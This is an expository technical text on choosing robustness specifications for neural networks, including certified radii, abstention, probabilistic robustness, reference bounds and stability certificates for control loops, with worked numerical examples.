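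## Choosing a specification the task can meet

A developer can check before any training whether a task allows a constant answer over a ball. The check needs knowledge of the task and the disturbance, but no model:

1. State what will disturb the input, how large the disturbance can be and in which norm. A sensor's data sheet gives its error. Rounding brightness to 256 levels moves a value by at most half a step, or about 0.002. An attacker's limit is an assumption that someone has to justify.
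2. Take a sample of inputs and measure how far each can move before its correct answer changes.
3. Find the share of inputs for which this distance is smaller than the disturbance. With 100 inputs and a share of 10%, the standard error is 3 points.
4. Choose what to certify. If the share is close to zero, one radius for all inputs will do. If it is moderate, the radius can vary or the model can abstain. If it covers most inputs, a constant answer is the wrong requirement.

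The first step should also include determining whether the disturbance changes the object or only the recording of it. Camera noise in a picture of a 3 doesn't change the correct answer, but redrawing part of the digit may change it to 8.

### Measuring where the correct answer changes

The easiest estimate to make uses labelled data. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, take the distance from each example to the nearest one with a different label. If each example's ball has a radius of up to half that distance, balls with different labels never overlap. The estimate is usually too large, because the nearest input with a different correct label is rarely in the dataset. On MNIST, people gave many digits a different label after changes of less than half the distance between classes. A wrong label in the data can instead make the estimate far too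 small.

A stricter estimate, R\*, also takes into account weighted averages of images. In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones find each training image's nearest neighbours in another class, using as many neighbours as the image has input values, and compute the ℓ2 distance from the image to the closest weighted average of those neighbours. R\* is the smallest such distance over all training images. At radii above R\*, robust training may have to give an image's label to a weighted average of images from another class.

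| Collection | Half the smallest distance between classes | R\* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |

The smaller figure in each row is the safer limit. On MNIST, that is half the class distance, because balls of radius 1.654 around the two closest digits would overlap.

R\* can mislead in both directions. Because it is a minimum, a single image can determine it, and Kienitz and colleagues had to remove two mislabelled SVHN images before calculating it. On CIFAR-10, only 132 of 450,000 blends lie closer than half the class distance, and most of those are blurred, with no recognisable object. Radii larger than R\* can also be useful. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, three times R\*, yet Bartoldson and colleagues' network withstood ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on most images. Kienitz and colleagues tested for harm indirectly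 by adding blends to the training set, and blends given the original image's label lowered test accuracy.

Paired measurements give the correct answer for two real objects that differ slightly, such as two molecules. Measurement error can look like a sudden change. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.42, even when the true values are equal. The available pairs may also be unrepresentative, because chemists choose which molecules to make.

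Experts can relabel perturbed inputs, as in the MNIST experiments, but they can judge only the changes that someone thought to show them. A radiologist looking at an altered scan also cannot know what a biopsy would have found. Several experts should label each input, because one person's uncertainty can look like a change of class.

With a simulator, a developer can perturb the starting values and compare the results. Searching for the worst perturbation is better than choosing perturbations at random, which tends to miss the most sensitive direction. For a linear function of 100 inputs, a random change typically moves the output about a tenth as far as the worst change of the same length. The simulator may also be too smooth, as the AI weather models were.

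Most of these errors make the distance look too large, because a better search can only find a closer change. Wrong labels and noisy measurements are the main exceptions.

Chowdhury and Urner turn the distances into a curve, the margin rate, which gives the share of inputs within r of the most accurate classifier's boundary. For two classes, they prove that if this share is 3%, the classifier with the best robust accuracy at r is at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate classifier. A slightly larger radius can sharply lower the best achievable robust accuracy. Suppose half the inputs lie at 0 with label A and half at 0.02 with label B. A classifier can be right and robust on all of them at a radius of 0.0099, but on only half at 0.0101.

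### What a uniform radius costs

Suppose a sensor has an error of up to 0.02, and the correct label for each input is either A or B. The correct label changes at a distance of 0.05 for 90% of inputs and at 0.01 for the other 10%. These fragile inputs come in pairs 0.02 apart, with one on each side of the boundary.

A model that is right everywhere can have a certified radius of 0.02 on at most 90% of inputs. A developer who tunes for certified accuracy at 0.02 can reach 95% by moving the model's boundary 0.01 into B's territory. This certifies the fragile A inputs, but the region classified as A now extends to the fragile B inputs, so the model misclassifies them. Clean accuracy falls from 100% to 95%, and all the errors are on B inputs. If B means "tumour", every error is a missed tumour, and the gain in certified accuracy isn't worth it.

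### Radii that vary by input

The developer could instead require a radius of 0.02 for most inputs and just under 0.01 for the fragile ones. A model that is right everywhere meets this requirement on every input, so clean accuracy can return to 100%. But the sensor's error still ranges from −0.02 to 0.02. If every value in that range is equally likely, a fragile input's reading crosses the boundary a quarter of the time, which makes 2.5% of all answers wrong.

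In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) describe an ideal specification in which each input's region contains every point closer to it than to any input of the other class. They prove that one classifier is constant within each region and still has the best possible accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions everywhere. Nearest-neighbour voting approaches this ideal if the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

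Chowdhury and Urner's practical version adds random points around each training example and gives them the example's label. The points come from a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. Chowdhury and Urner prove that this preserves accuracy for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example, provided that the same input always has the same true label. For inputs with ten values, their theorem requires at least about six billion examples.

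Adaptive certified training (Nurlanov et al.) sets each image's training radius according to what can currently be certified for the network. Each training step requires about 3.3 times as much computation as in standard IBP training. On CIFAR-10, the method raised clean accuracy from 48.94% to 62.21% at nearly the same average certified radius. But standard IBP with a weight of 0.8 on the clean loss reached 62.84%, with a slightly smaller average radius, so most of the gain at that point came from the clean loss. The adaptive method had a larger advantage at higher clean accuracy.

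These radii also depend on the network rather than on the task. An image that is easy for the network to classify can receive a radius, up to a common cap, that exceeds the distance at which its correct answer changes. A developer with measurements of that distance could give each training image its own cap.

When the two-vote system of Sun and colleagues uses randomised smoothing, the first vote can also determine which of several existing classifiers receives the input. Each classifier is trained for one noise level.

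### Abstaining near the boundary

A model can also decline to answer when it cannot certify its answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra output for this, whose score is

abstention score = max over rivals i of [score of i + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε].

Here j is the predicted label, and each K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of one label's score. If every K is 10 and ε is 0.02, the formula adds 0.4 to every other label's score. If cat scores 3.0, the model answers "cat" when dog scores 2.5 but abstains when dog scores 2.7.

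Whenever the model answers, its underlying prediction is constant within ε of the input. If the input is a sensor reading with an error of at most ε, the true value lies within that distance, so the noise has not changed the prediction. Leino and colleagues also prove that two inputs within 2ε of each other never get different labels, though the model may abstain on one or both. In the example, two readings of the same object can differ by up to 0.04, so ε = 0.02 is enough to rule out contradictory answers.

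Training treats abstention as an output that is never correct. Without this penalty, the model could satisfy the guarantee by always abstaining.

Abstaining leaves a share of inputs without an answer. Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 77.0% clean and 58.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, so it would abstain on at least 18.6% of images. For the best LipNeXt network, the corresponding minimum is 11%. An attacker can also force abstentions. But abstaining can make robustness possible where it otherwise isn't. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves this for an attacker who can move a network's internal features arbitrarily far within a random subspace.

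In the worked example, an ideal abstaining model answers only when the reading is more than 0.02 from the boundary. The ordinary inputs always get an answer, because their readings stay at least 0.03 away. The table compares the three designs, counting wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all inputs:

| Design | Wrong without noise | Wrong with random noise | Wrong with worst-case noise | Abstentions with random noise |
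|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform radius of 0.02 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | None |
| Varying radii | 0% | 2.5% | 10% | None |
| Abstention | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |

Varying radii are better than a uniform radius if the noise rarely comes near its limit, but worse if an attacker controls the noise. With random noise, abstention is better than varying radii if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as an abstention. A sensor with an error below 0.01 would remove the conflict, and may be cheaper than any of these designs.

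### Limiting the kind of change

A ball allows changes in every direction, including many that the expected disturbance cannot produce. For example, the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) has an ℓ∞ radius of 8/7 at the input (3, 1). If the only disturbance is a calibration drift that raises the first value by t and lowers the second by t, the score changes by 3t − 4t = −t. The score starts at 8, so the prediction holds for a drift of up to 8, seven times the ℓ∞ radius.

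The same idea works for transformations such as brightness and contrast. A verifier can treat the brightness shift as the only input and add a first layer that turns it into an image. It then searches one interval instead of one for each of 3,072 pixel values. Rotation is harder because each pixel depends on the angle in a complicated way, which makes the bounds looser. The certificate covers only the listed transformations, and an attacker may use others.

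A set can also extend further on one side of an input than on the other. *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues) gives the example of an input x = 0.3 that can range from 0 to 1, with a boundary at 0.5. A symmetric certificate covers 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric one covers 0 to 0.5.

The program Amoeba looks for separate lower and upper limits on each value in an input and maximises the volume of the resulting box. The exact problem is at least as hard as ordinary verification, so Amoeba uses interval bounds and finds a smaller box than the ideal. The optimisation must be repeated for each input. The largest box may also extend mainly in directions that don't matter to the user, so a developer who knows the likely disturbance should fix the shape first and maximise only its size.

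### Tolerating a few failures

Probabilistic robustness requires the prediction to stay the same on all but a share κ of the ball. The developer can test this by sampling, without access to the network's weights. If the label stays the same at 688 random points, then with 99.9% confidence it changes on less than 1% of the ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training method for this goal that needs considerably less computation than adversarial training. Sampling also gives information at radii where a verifier can prove nothing. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents this as a main reason to estimate how likely violations are.

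Accuracy can be much higher under this definition. Zhang and Sun report 90.63% for a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255 with κ = 0.1, whereas the record for certified accuracy at that radius is 66.04%.

But the guarantee against an attacker nearly disappears in high dimensions. Zhang and Sun prove that under the best possible classifier, an input that passes is fully robust within a smaller ℓ∞ ball of radius

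ε·(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)),

where n is the number of input values. With κ = 0.1, this is 55% of ε for two inputs but only 0.05% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. At 2/255 it amounts to a thousandth of a brightness step.

Tests with attacks confirm the difference. *ProCerDCL* (2026) certifies networks that a compiler has optimised, and one of its tests allowed random changes to a patch of nine pixels. An attack succeeded within the certified radius on 43% of images with one compiler and 36% with another. A random sample can easily miss a single direction in which an attack succeeds, so these results don't indicate an error in the method.

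Probabilistic robustness suits random disturbances with a known distribution, and test points should come from that distribution instead of being spread evenly over a ball. Zhang and Sun note that aviation safety rules also limit the probability of failure instead of requiring it to be zero.

### Staying close to a reference

When the correct output changes within the ball, a certificate can require the model to follow it. Let s be a trusted reference, such as a simulator. The requirement becomes

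|f(x + δ) − s(x + δ)| ≤ τ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

In the earlier example with correct outputs of 20 and 30, a reference bound with τ = 2 accepts outputs of 19 and 31. When the bound holds, the model's true error is at most τ plus the reference's error.

If the reference is another network, such as the original version of a compressed model, a verifier can join the two and bound the difference between their outputs. If the reference is a simulator, it usually has to run at selected points. With one input, a grid spacing of h, and Lipschitz constants L_f for the model and L_s for the simulator, the gap between their outputs can exceed the largest gap on the grid by at most (L_f + L_s)·h/2. If both constants are 10 and the spacing is 0.001, this is 0.01. With five inputs and 1,000 grid points for each, the same method needs 10¹⁵ simulator runs.

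Chowdhury and Urner propose a similar rule for labels, which requires a model to keep the same label at least as far from each input as the most accurate classifier does. The rule therefore does not penalise the most accurate classifier for changing its label at the right place. Nobody knows that classifier exactly, so in practice the developer has to use distances measured in the data instead. The rule also does not penalise a model for keeping its label too far from an input, so over-robustness has to be tested separately.

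### Forecasting a system that amplifies errors

A forecaster has two ways to set a target that a good model of a chaotic system can meet. One is to forecast probabilities. Suppose the starting value of the logistic map is equally likely to lie anywhere within 0.001 of a measured 0.3. Nobody can predict the exact value after 20 steps, but it has about a 20% chance of being below 0.1.

This probability is far more stable than the value itself. If the measurement shifts by 10⁻⁶, the old and new ranges of starting values, each 0.002 wide, still overlap on all but 0.05% of their length. The chance of any later event can therefore change by at most 0.05 percentage points, however many steps follow. A certificate that limits changes in the forecast probabilities no longer conflicts with accuracy.

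A probabilistic forecast far ahead loses detail because it gives only the long-run frequency of each outcome. One outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, so the developer needs many forecasts to check that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

The other way is to shorten the forecast horizon. With a measurement error of 0.001, forecasts of the logistic map are useful for at most 7.6 steps, according to the limit in the previous section. A system can forecast seven steps, measure again and restart. This works only if new measurements arrive in time and seven steps of warning are enough.

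### Certifying the loop instead of the predictor

Often the forecast matters only because something acts on it. A self-driving car, for example, must stay in its lane, and frequent corrections can keep it there even if small errors would otherwise grow quickly.

Take a simplified vehicle whose distance e from the lane centre, in metres, doubles at every time step without steering. An offset of 0.02 then grows to 0.64 in five steps. Now let a camera measure e with an error ν of up to 0.02, and let the controller steer back by 1.5 times the measured offset. Wind adds a push w of up to 0.01. The next offset is

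2e − 1.5(e + ν) + w = 0.5e − 1.5ν + w.

If the lane allows 0.5 metres on either side, a car that starts anywhere inside it has an offset of at most 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.29 metres at the next step. It is still in the lane, so the same argument applies to every later step. Over time the offset settles to within 0.08 metres. Steering reduces the factor that multiplies old errors from 2 to 0.5, so they shrink with each step.

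The calculation also gives a specification for the network that reads the camera. The car stays in its lane as long as 0.25 + 1.5ν + 0.01 is at most 0.5, so the camera error ν can be up to 0.16 metres. The developer can certify the network's estimate against the true offset with τ = 0.16, and does not need the estimate to be constant over any ball.

The proof applies only if the equation describes the vehicle correctly everywhere in the lane, the wind stays within its limit, the steering can move the car by almost a metre per step, and measurements arrive on time. If measurements are one step late, the same controller makes the offset swing from side to side and grow by about 22% a step. The hardest condition to establish is the limit on camera error, because it must hold for every scene the car meets, and certificates around a set of test images do not show that it does.

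For more complicated systems, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls along every path the system can take. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, learn such functions from recorded trajectories. Their strongest results assume incremental stability, which means that the distance between two trajectories obeys

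distance at time t ≤ β·(starting distance)·e^(−ρt) + γε/ρ

when disturbances of size up to ε act on one of them. The constants β, ρ and γ describe the system. The first term shrinks, whereas in a chaotic system it would grow, and the second limits the total effect of the disturbances. A chaotic system has this property only if a controller has already tamed it.

The method also assumes that sensors observe the full state and that the system stays within a bounded region. Even then, a learned function can fail on a new trajectory. The probability of failure falls roughly in proportion to the number of recorded trajectories. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work needed tens of thousands of trajectories to get this probability below 1% for a system with many variables. They show that protecting against disturbances adds little to the number of trajectories needed. They tested the method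 on a simulated damped pendulum.
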